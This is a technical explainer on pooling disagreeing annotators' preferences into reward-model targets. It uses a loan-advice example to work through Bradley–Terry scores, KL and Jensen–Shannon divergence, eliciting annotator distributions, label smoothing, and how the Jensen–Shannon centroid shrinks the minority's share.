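# The Jensen–Shannon centroid as a way to pool annotators' preferences for reward models

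## Background: how several people's judgements become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice is tactful. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model gives each response a single score, but annotators often disagree, so developers have to decide how to combine their judgements.

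Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid his last loan. Response A gives reasons for and against the loan and leaves the decision to the user. Response B advises against the loan in two blunt sentences. Ten annotators read both responses and pick the one they prefer. Seven pick A and three pick B.

### From ten votes to one label

Annotators compare responses instead of writing them because comparing is easier. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one long before they can write a good one. Nobody knows how to write human preferences down as a formula, so the comparisons serve as a proxy. A comparison shows only that the annotator preferred one response to the other, and both may be poor. Some interfaces let annotators mark how strongly they prefer a response on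 a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a winner and a loser before training.

A vote also carries less information than the judgement behind it. Suppose an annotator could answer the loan question afresh many times and would pick A eight times out of ten. Her annotator distribution, the probabilities with which she would give each possible answer to this item, is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, written (0.8, 0.2). Each time she answers, though, she casts a single vote, which appears in the data as (1, 0) or (0, 1). A distribution with all its probability on one answer is called a hard vote.

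To train on the ten annotators together, a developer can make a pooled target, a single distribution that represents all of them. Majority rule gives (1, 0), which discards the three votes for B. Averaging the ten hard votes gives (0.7, 0.3), which statisticians call the linear pool. This is a soft label, a training label that spreads its probability over several answers. Other rules, such as the Jensen–Shannon centroid, can give different numbers for the same ten people.

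### From the label to a score

The usual bridge from preferences to scores is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that goes with his textbook, starts from the idea that each response has a hidden, positive strength. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then A's share of their combined strength, so strengths of 7 and 3 give 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7. A neural network can output negative numbers, so the next step is to write each strength as e raised to the power of a score. With score a for response A and score b for response B:

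P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The log odds of preferring A equal the difference between the scores: ln[P/(1 − P)] = a − b. For a probability of 0.7, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10.85 and 10 express the same preference as scores of 0.85 and 0. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" and says it has survived because it worked in early RLHF.

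In the most common design the reward model is itself a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into the score. For every comparison in the data, training tries to lower this loss:

loss = −ln P(winner over loser)

The loss is small when the winner already has much the higher score, and it grows when the loser does. It is the binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for sorting things into two classes. Now suppose the developer skips the pooling and feeds in all ten comparisons about the loan separately. Seven of them contribute −ln P, where P is the model's probability for A, and three contribute −ln(1 − P). The average is

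loss = −0.7 ln P − 0.3 ln(1 − P)

and the soft label (0.7, 0.3) leads to exactly the same expression. Ten separate hard votes and their average therefore pull the reward model towards the same gap. The majority label pulls it somewhere else, as a few values show.

| Score gap a − b | P(A over B) | Loss with label (0.7, 0.3) | Loss with majority label (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
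| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85 and rises beyond it, whereas with the majority label it keeps falling as the gap widens. Training a real reward model on the majority label doesn't widen the gap indefinitely, because the same parameters are used for many other prompts and developers typically make only one pass through the data, but it still pushes the gap to be large. The pooling rule therefore affects the reward through one number per pair. If a rule returned (0.8, 0.2) for these ten people, the loss would be lowest at a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, instead of 0.85.

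Developers then turn to the policy, which is the language model they want to improve, seen as a distribution over the responses it might give. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In its usual form the objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, β sets its weight, and KL is a measure of difference that the next few paragraphs define. Only the scores enter this step. Whatever the ten annotators disagreed about survives, if at all, in the size of the gap.

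### Measuring how far apart two judgements are

The Jensen–Shannon centroid is a kind of middle point, and to find a middle point one needs a measure of distance. The relevant measure builds on entropy. For a distribution p over possible answers x,

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

where an answer with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. Entropy measures indecision. A hard vote has entropy 0 and the distribution (0.8, 0.2) has entropy 0.50. An even split has ln 2, about 0.69, which is the most that two answers allow.

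The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. It is the expected log ratio of their probabilities, taken under the first:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19. In the opposite direction it is 0.22, so the order matters. The reward model's loss already includes a KL divergence. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, derives the general identity that cross-entropy equals the entropy of the label plus the KL divergence from the label to the prediction. The label (0.7, 0.3) has an entropy of 0.61, so the loss in the table never goes below 0.61. Training can only remove the KL part, which is 0.08 when the two scores start out equal.

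The KL divergence from p to q is infinite if p gives some probability to an answer and q gives it none. This is a problem for hard votes. From (0.8, 0.2) to the hard vote (1, 0), for instance, the term for B is 0.2 ln(0.2/0), which is infinite. Suppose a pooling rule picks the target with the smallest summed KL divergence to the annotators. One hard vote for A would make the sum infinite for every target that gives B any probability. With hard votes on both sides, as in the loan example, the sum would be infinite for every target.

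The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence gets round this by comparing each distribution with the midpoint of the two, m = (p + q)/2, and averaging:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

For (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0), the midpoint is (0.9, 0.1). The two KL terms are 0.044 and 0.105, so the JS divergence, their average, is 0.075. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change it.

Nielsen (2019), in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, sets out the two properties that matter most for pooling. JS divergence stays finite when one distribution gives an answer zero probability, and it never exceeds ln 2. Both properties hold because JS divergence compares each distribution, p and q, with their midpoint m. For every answer x, m(x) is at least half of p(x), so the ratio p(x)/m(x) is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most ln 2. The same holds for q. The divergence equals ln 2 only when the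 two distributions have no answer in common, as with a hard vote for A and a hard vote for B.

The JS centroid of a group of annotators is the distribution c that minimizes the sum of JS(pᵢ, c) over all annotators i. Because JS is capped at ln 2, no annotator can add more than that to the sum, however extreme the vote. The centroid is therefore well defined for hard votes, unlike the KL rule above, but that doesn't make it a fair summary of a divided group. Nielsen gives an algorithm for computing the centroid and tests it on histograms of grey-scale images, which doesn't show that it suits people's judgements.

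### Two ways to arrive at 7 to 3

Entropy describes one annotator and JS divergence describes a pair, and a split vote can have its source in either place.

In one version of the loan example, all ten annotators have the same distribution, (0.7, 0.3). Each finds the two responses close, leans towards A, and might vote differently tomorrow. Such a group would split exactly 7 to 3 about 27 per cent of the time. Each annotator's entropy is 0.61 and the JS divergence between any two of them is zero, so all the indecision is within-annotator uncertainty.

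Seven annotators might instead be sure that a chatbot should leave such a decision to the user, while the other three are just as sure that a user with an unreliable brother deserves a plain warning. Each annotator's entropy would then be zero, but the JS divergence between any of the seven and any of the three would be ln 2, the maximum. Asking the same people again would not reduce this between-annotator disagreement.

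In both versions the average is (0.7, 0.3), and a reward model trained on it aims for a gap of 0.85. The Bradley–Terry formula uses one probability per pair, which doesn't show whether 0.7 is each person's leaning or the share of people on one side. A 2026 survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats RLHF as the statistical problem of inferring a hidden reward from preferences that are noisy and may also be heterogeneous. Averaging is sensible if the votes are noisy readings of one shared leaning, and more annotators will then give a better estimate. If the annotators want different things, 0.7 is an accurate count of the sides but describes nobody's view. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, still lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the open questions about preference data, and real datasets presumably contain some of each.

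### How much still depends on human preferences

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward at this stage of training. Where a program can check the answer, developers can use the check as the reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning uses no reward model, because every prompt in its training data has an answer that a program can verify. Language models also do much of the annotating. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI preference less than a cent. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people label a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models use it as a guide to label far more. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon training recipe in *Rufus-Air*. Without commissioning new human labels, they begin reinforcement learning with automatically checked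 rewards for reasoning and code, and end with RLHF for open-ended quality. The RLHF stage raised their model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent.

Yet developers still use human preferences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, write that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in training AI assistants after the initial training on large bodies of text. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI preferences goes into the latest models. It is therefore hard to say how much any pooling rule matters in practice. The choice of rule seems to matter most for requests like the one about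 the loan, where no program can determine which response is better and the only evidence is people's judgements, direct or imitated.

Is the Jensen–Shannon centroid a defensible pooled target for such requests when annotators disagree? And what do we lose by using a single reward, whichever rule produced its target?

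## Where each annotator's distribution comes from

Computing the centroid requires a distribution from every annotator, but most preference datasets record one hard vote per person. These data don't include the 0.8 for the annotator in the loan example, and collecting more votes from other people wouldn't reveal it.

It is also not obvious how people turn a leaning into a vote. An annotator who leans 0.8 towards A may vote for B one time in five, as if drawing at random from her distribution, or she may always vote for A. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give an extreme case in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*. If every annotator is 51 per cent sure of one label and 49 per cent sure of another, all of them vote for the first, and the average of their votes gives the second label no weight even though each annotator was almost evenly split.

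### Asking for a probability

The direct remedy is to ask people how sure they are. Collins and colleagues recruited 248 people online and showed each one 27 small photographs, two of them repeats. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten categories such as frog and truck. For each photograph, participants named the most probable category and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could also name a second category and give its probability, and they ticked any category the photograph definitely did not show. This produced 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 images, most of which the researchers had picked because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

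Even these answers leave some probability unassigned. If an annotator gives "truck" 70 per cent and "automobile" 20 per cent, 10 per cent remains, and the researchers had to choose whether to spread it over all the other categories or only over those she had not ruled out. This problem doesn't arise when she compares only two responses, because the probability she gives one determines the probability of the other.

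Collins and colleagues then trained image classifiers on the labels and, for comparison, on an older set of hard votes from about 51 people per image. Stated probabilities from about six people worked nearly as well as the 51 votes, with a classifier loss of 1.37 against 1.33. A single hard label per image gave a loss of 2.03. But the six people took longer in total, about 192 seconds per image against 92 for the 51, because a stated probability took a median of 32 seconds and a hard vote 1.8 seconds. The researchers concede that, given these times, the advantage of their labels is unclear.

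Pooling uses the probabilities an annotator states, so it matters whether they match the annotator's actual distribution. On the repeated images, only about 7 per cent of people changed their most probable label, so the answers were fairly stable. But Collins and colleagues acknowledge that "50%" may not mean the same thing to two people, and a pooling rule treats both answers as the same.

A probability is harder to interpret for a preference than for a photograph. A photograph either shows a truck or doesn't, so 70 per cent is a degree of belief about that fact. For the two answers about the loan, 0.8 could mean that the annotator would choose A eight times in ten, that she is 80 per cent sure A is better by some standard, or that she expects 80 per cent of people to choose it. Which meaning applies depends on how the question is worded. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026)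 contrasts asking whether most people would find an output offensive with asking whether the system should be able to produce it. The first question asks the annotator to report other people's views, and the second asks for her own judgement. Collins and colleagues blurred this distinction by also asking participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond.

### Grades such as "slightly better"

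Grades are quicker to collect than probabilities, but they have to be converted into numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one scheme that sets "significantly better" to 0.95, "better" to 0.85, "slightly better" to 0.75 and "negligibly better" to 0.65. The paper calls such assignments arbitrary, and they are not derived from the annotators' behaviour. Other developers use grades without converting them to probabilities. Llama 2's developers tried requiring a larger score gap for stronger grades, and the developers of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, multiplied the loss by up to three, depending on the grade.

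Afsharrad and colleagues learn the conversion from data instead. Their reward model computes the score gap s between two responses, and a series of thresholds tₖ divides the possible gaps into one interval per grade:

P(grade k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(s − tₖ))

Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together until the grades people gave become probable. The model then predicts held-out grades to within one level about 85 per cent of the time. Fitting the thresholds removes the hand-picked numbers, but all annotators share the same gap and thresholds. The method therefore yields one distribution over grades for each pair of responses, whereas the centroid needs a separate one for each annotator. It also can't distinguish a hesitant annotator from one who avoids strong words.

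Another option is to tell annotators what share of the population each phrase stands for. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling them that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population prefers the response. The paper assumes that annotators' answers average out to the population share, even if each answer is far off. Suppose the true share is 0.8 and the scale offers only 0, 0.5 and 1. If 40 per cent of annotators answer 0.5 and 60 per cent answer 1, the average is still 0.8.

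The assumption justifies taking an average, but it doesn't justify using the centroid, which is not always an average. Under the guideline, every annotator also predicts other people's preferences, so two annotators who give different numbers may have the same preferences and disagree only about what the public prefers.

### Asking the same question again

Asking annotators the same question more than once comes closest to measuring their distributions. An annotator whose distribution is (0.8, 0.2), and who answers independently each time, gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) happens to report the same rate for a study in which people compared chatbot responses to their own past queries. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response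 as before in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent), where a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

The 68 per cent agreement rate doesn't show that each judgement had a probability of 0.8. The rate would be the same if 36 per cent of the judgements were completely firm and 64 per cent were coin tosses. One repeat per item can therefore be used to describe a group of judgements, but estimating a single person's distribution on an item would take many more. Even ten repeats would leave a standard error of about 0.13 around a true value of 0.8, and by the tenth the annotator would be remembering her answer instead of judging.

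Repeats are more useful for checking the other methods. People who had said "slightly better" chose the same side again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6 per cent), and those who had said "much better" did so in 34 of 46 (73.9 per cent). If a soft label is meant as the chance that a person would repeat their choice, 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for the strongest grade look too high, although the samples are small. The grades are still informative, since people repeated their choice more often when they had given the stronger grade.

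Stability also varies with the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Judging similarity is presumably easier than deciding which response one would rather receive.

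### Whether the answers are preferences at all

An annotator who changes her answer may be torn between two good responses, or she may have no view and be clicking only because the task requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that developers must find out which before they combine any answers. It draws on survey research, which has found since the 1960s that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Pooling assumes that each input reflects something about what a person values. A pooling rule still counts inputs that don't, and it can't distinguish a random click against the majority from real disagreement.

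Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four kinds:

- **non-attitudes**, with no preference behind them, which they would exclude or give less weight;
- **constructed preferences**, which shift with the framing but carry some information;
- **measurement artefacts**, such as a misread task, which call for a better task or better screening;
- **genuine preferences**, which are fit for training.

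Their examples come partly from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they looked only at large differences, these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

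To see how this affects a pooled label, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They calculated each annotator's inconsistency ratio by dividing the variance of her ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected if her ratings were grouped at random. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". They report that filtering out the high-inconsistency annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half also gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so the filter made the pooled verdicts stricter as well as less noisy.

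In the detailed results, the verdict flips for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent) when only the more consistent half votes, and for 11 when only the less consistent half does. Together these make 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure seems to add both comparisons.

The ratio compares ratings of different prompts on one theme, so it doesn't check whether a rater would score the same prompt the same way twice, either. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from benign to plainly harmful, so a rater who draws careful distinctions within a theme could appear inconsistent. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, whether such filtering improves a reward model is still an open question.

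The argument doesn't depend on the 18.6 per cent, and other evidence suggests that stated preferences can be shallow. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and they didn't notice 91 per cent of the swaps. Poor memory for the texts may partly explain this.

As a basic check that each annotator answers consistently, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their worked example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The check would not catch two annotators who consistently read "helpful" in different ways, one as "informative" and the other as "emotionally supportive". Pooling their answers would combine responses to two different questions.

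### Borrowing from other answers

If the annotators are no longer available, a developer can train a model to predict their answers. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) lists several designs, including a separate model for each annotator and a shared model with one output per annotator. Another approach is to show a language model examples of one person's past answers and ask it to answer new items as that person would. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in a competition on learning from disagreement, reports that such models pick up individual habits, such as one annotator's tendency to choose the label 0 unusually often.

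These methods use a person's answers to other items and assume that her habits carry over, which may be only loosely true for any single item. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators are much easier to recognize from a group of their answers than from one. The predicted probability also mixes the annotator's indecision with the model's uncertainty about her. The model may predict (0.6, 0.4) for someone with firm views who has answered few questions, and the pooling rule will then treat her as hesitant.

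Describing a persona to a language model, without any past answers, looks weaker still. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), labels from the same model playing different experts agreed more closely (a kappa of 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than labels from different models playing the same expert (0.48 to 0.64). The labels depended more on the choice of model than on the expert it was meant to imitate.

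An older family of methods estimates how reliable each annotator is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer an annotator might report, given the true answer. The method assumes that every comparison has one true preference, even though the rows of the matrix look like annotator distributions. It would therefore treat the three people who want a blunt warning about the brother as unreliable judges of what the other seven want.

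The crudest substitute for an annotator's own distribution is the share of answers in a group, such as people of the same age or political leaning. This assumes that the group's members are alike. Li and colleagues found that their annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9 per cent with interactions between traits. Most of the variance lay between prompts, which limits what traits could explain, but *Who and What?* (2026) likewise attributes much of the variation in labels to individual differences on particular items. If a group splits 7 to 3 and every member is assigned (0.7, 0.3), people who firmly disagree with each other are all represented as unsure. Totals for the whole population are even less informative. According to *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*,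 aggregate pairwise data cannot determine both the sizes of the subgroups and their preferences, however much of it is collected.

### How many people to ask

A larger panel gives a better estimate of how annotators split, but it can't make any one person's distribution more precise. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how much the estimate improves using ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether the second sentence in each of 3,113 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli drew between 3 and 100 of the annotators for each pair, averaged their hard votes into a soft label, and trained a small language model on the soft labels.

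Kohli measured the KL divergence from the 100-person distribution to the model's prediction on new sentence pairs. Kohli also measured the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy on these pairs, which is high when the model's predictions are uncertain on the same items that people disagree about. The table gives results as a share of the possible improvement, which is the difference between training on majority labels and training on all 100 votes.

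| Annotators per item | Matching the distribution (KL) | Finding the disputed items (entropy correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About 10 annotators are therefore enough to match the distribution, while finding the disputed items takes 20 to 50. Kohli attributes this to KL depending mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which can be estimated well from a few votes. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which a sample of three or five people often misses. A second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, showed the same pattern. Three annotators were enough for 90 per cent of the improvement in matching the distribution, but only 62 per cent of the improvement in finding disputed items.

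The exact thresholds may not transfer to preference data. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) points out that ChaosNLI contains only items on which three of five original annotators had agreed, which makes it more contentious than most datasets. The best number of raters also depends on what the labels are for. In the statistical tests that *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined on the same chatbot-safety data, that number rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for raters' habits across items. With a fixed budget, more labels per item mean fewer items, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work finding that labelling more items is sometimes the better use of the money.

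Few preference datasets come near these numbers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports that most existing datasets have too few raters for reliable probabilities, so it used a language model to supply preference labels. Kohli's thresholds also apply to averaged votes, whereas the centroid takes a separate distribution from each annotator. Even a hundred hard votes don't record how uncertain each annotator was.

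### Turning 1.0 into 0.9

The easiest way to get a softer distribution is to invent one by label smoothing. This takes a fraction α of the probability away from the chosen answer and spreads it evenly over all K possible answers, so the chosen one keeps 1 − α + α/K. With two responses and α = 0.2, a vote of (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.1). The new distribution implies that the annotator would choose the other response one time in ten, although nothing she said supports that.

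Smoothing alters every quantity that a pooling rule uses, even though the change looks small. The table shows the results of applying different amounts of smoothing to seven votes for A and three for B.

| Chosen answer gets | Entropy of each annotator | JS divergence between opposite votes | Average of the ten | Score gap it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
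| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

At 0.9, the measured disagreement between the two camps falls by almost half, although no annotator's preference has changed. The average moves from 0.70 to 0.66, and the score gap shrinks by more than a fifth. The centroid also moves, but by a different amount.

Smoothing also gives every annotator the same uncertainty on every item, and a model can't learn which items are ambiguous from labels that are all equally soft. Kohli tested this by smoothing majority labels at five strengths. The entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, no better than the 0.49 without smoothing, but it reached 0.64 with real soft labels.

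Smoothing a whole panel's counts is safer than smoothing one annotator's vote. Kohli added a third of a vote to each of the three answers, and ten annotators then matched the distribution almost as well as a hundred. With two responses, the equivalent is adding half a vote to each, which turns the panel's 7 to 3 into 7.5 to 3.5 and lowers A's share from 0.70 to 0.68. The same addition would lower a single annotator's vote from 1.0 to 0.75, because one vote is too little evidence to outweigh it.

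Data from repeated questions give a less arbitrary smoothing value. If people choose the same response again 68 per cent of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the best forecast after one vote for A is 0.68 for A, well below 0.9. An annotator who favours one response with probability 0.8 would repeat her choice at this rate, but the forecast is lower than 0.8 because her one recorded vote may have gone against her preference. However, 0.68 is an average over people and items, so using it would give the same distribution to an annotator with a firm preference and one who chose at random. A published centroid of smoothed votes should therefore include the smoothing value.

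## How the Jensen–Shannon centroid is computed and what it does to a minority

Once every annotator has a distribution, whether elicited, predicted or smoothed, the rest is calculation. A developer may want some annotators to count for more than others, so the general definition gives annotator i a positive weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The JS centroid is then the distribution c that minimizes

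w₁ JS(p₁, c) + w₂ JS(p₂, c) + … + wₙ JS(pₙ, c)

where p₁ to pₙ are the annotator distributions over the same list of answers. This weighted form comes from Nielsen (2020), in *On a Generalization of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Jensen–Shannon Centroid*, the journal version of the 2019 preprint. With equal weights, it gives the same c as the plain sum.

Annotators with identical distributions can share one entry. Seven hard votes for A and three for B give the same centroid as one vote for A with weight 0.7 and one for B with weight 0.3. The centroid therefore depends only on each option's share of the votes, so a split of 700 to 300 gives the same target as 7 to 3.

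No published study reports what the centroid does to split votes on chatbot responses, so the values for split votes here are calculated from the definition and can be checked with a calculator. The Python library *pyBregMan* (2024) also computes JS centroids for distributions over a finite list of answers, though its worked example uses pixel brightness in images.

### Why there is only one centroid

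The JS centroid is unique because its objective is strictly convex. A straight line joining any two points on the graph of a strictly convex function lies above the graph between them. Such a function can't have two lowest points, because its value halfway between them would be lower still. If several targets could be equally good, the result might depend on which software computed it.

Nielsen shows that JS(p, c) is strictly convex in c by checking that its second derivative is positive. A weighted sum of strictly convex functions is strictly convex too, so the whole objective has one minimum. With two answers the check takes a few lines and covers hard votes. Write q for the probability that the target gives to A, pᵢ for the probability that annotator i gives to A, and mᵢ = (pᵢ + q)/2 for the midpoint. The second derivative of the objective is

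1 / [2q(1 − q)] − ¼ Σ wᵢ / [mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)]

The curve x(1 − x) is an arch, so its height at the midpoint mᵢ is more than half its height at q. Before weighting, each fraction in the sum is therefore smaller than 2/[q(1 − q)]. A quarter of their weighted average is then smaller than the first term, so the difference is always positive.

Uniqueness also means that any standard method for convex problems will find the same point, as Nielsen (2010) points out in *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality*.

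### The concave-convex procedure

The centroid has no general formula, unlike the mean. Nielsen and Boltz (2010), in *The Burbea-Rao and Bhattacharyya centroids*, study a broad family of centroids that includes this one, and find that most of them require a numerical search. The search that Nielsen uses starts from another way to write the JS divergence, as the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two distributions:

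JS(p, c) = H((p + c)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(c)

Let F be the negative entropy, F(p) = −H(p), which is a convex function. The terms H(pᵢ) don't depend on c, so dropping them changes nothing about where the minimum lies. What remains is

½F(c) − Σ wᵢ F((pᵢ + c)/2)

The objective is one convex function minus another. The concave-convex procedure replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current guess, which leaves a function that is easy to minimize. This simpler function equals the objective at the current guess and is never below it elsewhere, so moving to its minimum cannot raise the objective. In general, as *Total Jensen divergences* (2013) notes, the procedure descends steadily to a local optimum. Here the objective is strictly convex, so the local optimum is the centroid.

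The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with the weighted mean of the annotator distributions.
2. Find the midpoint between the current guess and each annotator's distribution.
3. Compute the gradient of F at each midpoint. For each answer this is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of one fixed reference answer. Average these values over the annotators, using their weights.
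4. Invert the gradient, which means finding the distribution that has these average log ratios. To do so, exponentiate the averages and rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Use this distribution as the new guess and return to step 2, until the objective hardly changes.

Unlike ordinary gradient descent, this method has no step size to tune. Steps 3 and 4 average logarithms and exponentiate the result, which gives a geometric mean, so each new guess is the logarithmic pool of the midpoints. If the current guess is already the centroid, the next guess is the same.

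Nielsen describes the algorithm for histograms with no empty bins, but a hard vote always has an empty bin. The algorithm still works if each answer gets some probability from at least one annotator. Each answer then has some probability in the starting guess and at least half of that in every midpoint, so all the logarithms are finite. An answer that gets no probability from any annotator can be left out. If all the votes are for A, the centroid is (1, 0), with no computation needed.

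### Two answers, and one step by hand

For a comparison between two responses, the gradient of F is the log odds, ln[x/(1 − x)], or logit(x) for short. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives ½ logit(q) − ½ Σ wᵢ logit((pᵢ + q)/2) = 0, and therefore

logit(q) = Σ wᵢ logit((pᵢ + q)/2)

The log odds of the centroid q equal the weighted average of the log odds at the midpoints. Because the midpoints also depend on q, the procedure computes this average from the current guess for q and uses the result to get the next guess.

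Take the seven votes for A and three for B on the loan question. The mean is 0.7, so the first guess is q = 0.7. The midpoint with a vote for A is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85, and its log odds are ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735. The midpoint with a vote for B is (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35, with log odds of ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.619. The weighted average is

0.7 × 1.735 − 0.3 × 0.619 = 1.029

and the probability with these log odds is 1/(1 + e^(−1.029)) = 0.737. The first step has moved the target from 0.700 to 0.737. The next two steps give 0.761 and 0.778, the tenth gives 0.813, and the sequence settles at 0.817.

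Convergence is linear, meaning that each step removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining error. Near the end, that fraction is about 28 per cent for a 7 to 3 split but only about 10 per cent for a 9 to 1 split. The pseudo-code in Nielsen's preprint runs for a number of iterations that the user fixes in advance, so it can stop before converging. After ten steps on a 9 to 1 split, B's share is 0.0076, about four times its final value of 0.0019. A developer who stops too early will publish a target between the mean and the centroid, which gives the minority a larger share than the centroid does.

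### The minority's share shrinks

With hard votes the two-answer equation becomes simpler. Let a be the share of votes for A, and let r = 1 − q be the probability that the centroid gives to B. Every midpoint is now either (1 + q)/2 or q/2. Writing out the logarithms and collecting terms gives

a ln(1 + 1/q) = (1 − a) ln(1 + 1/r)

The table shows the solutions for several splits, with the score gaps they imply in a Bradley–Terry reward model.

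| Votes, A to B | Mean | Centroid | B's share in the centroid | Score gap from the mean | Score gap from the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0.60 | 0.663 | 0.337 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.768 | 0.232 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.70 | 0.817 | 0.183 | 0.85 | 1.49 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 1.39 | 2.78 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.0019 | 2.20 | 6.24 |

The centroid gives the minority less than its share of the votes in every row, and the loss grows with the size of the majority. It leaves only an even split unchanged. The minority keeps more than four fifths of its share at 60 to 40, less than a third at 80 to 20, and about a fiftieth at 90 to 10.

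To check the table without solving for q, rearrange the equation so that it gives the vote share for a chosen centroid:

a = ln(1 + 1/r) / [ln(1 + 1/q) + ln(1 + 1/r)]

The target for A is q = 0.9 when A's share of the votes is a = 0.76, and q = 0.99 when it is a = 0.87.

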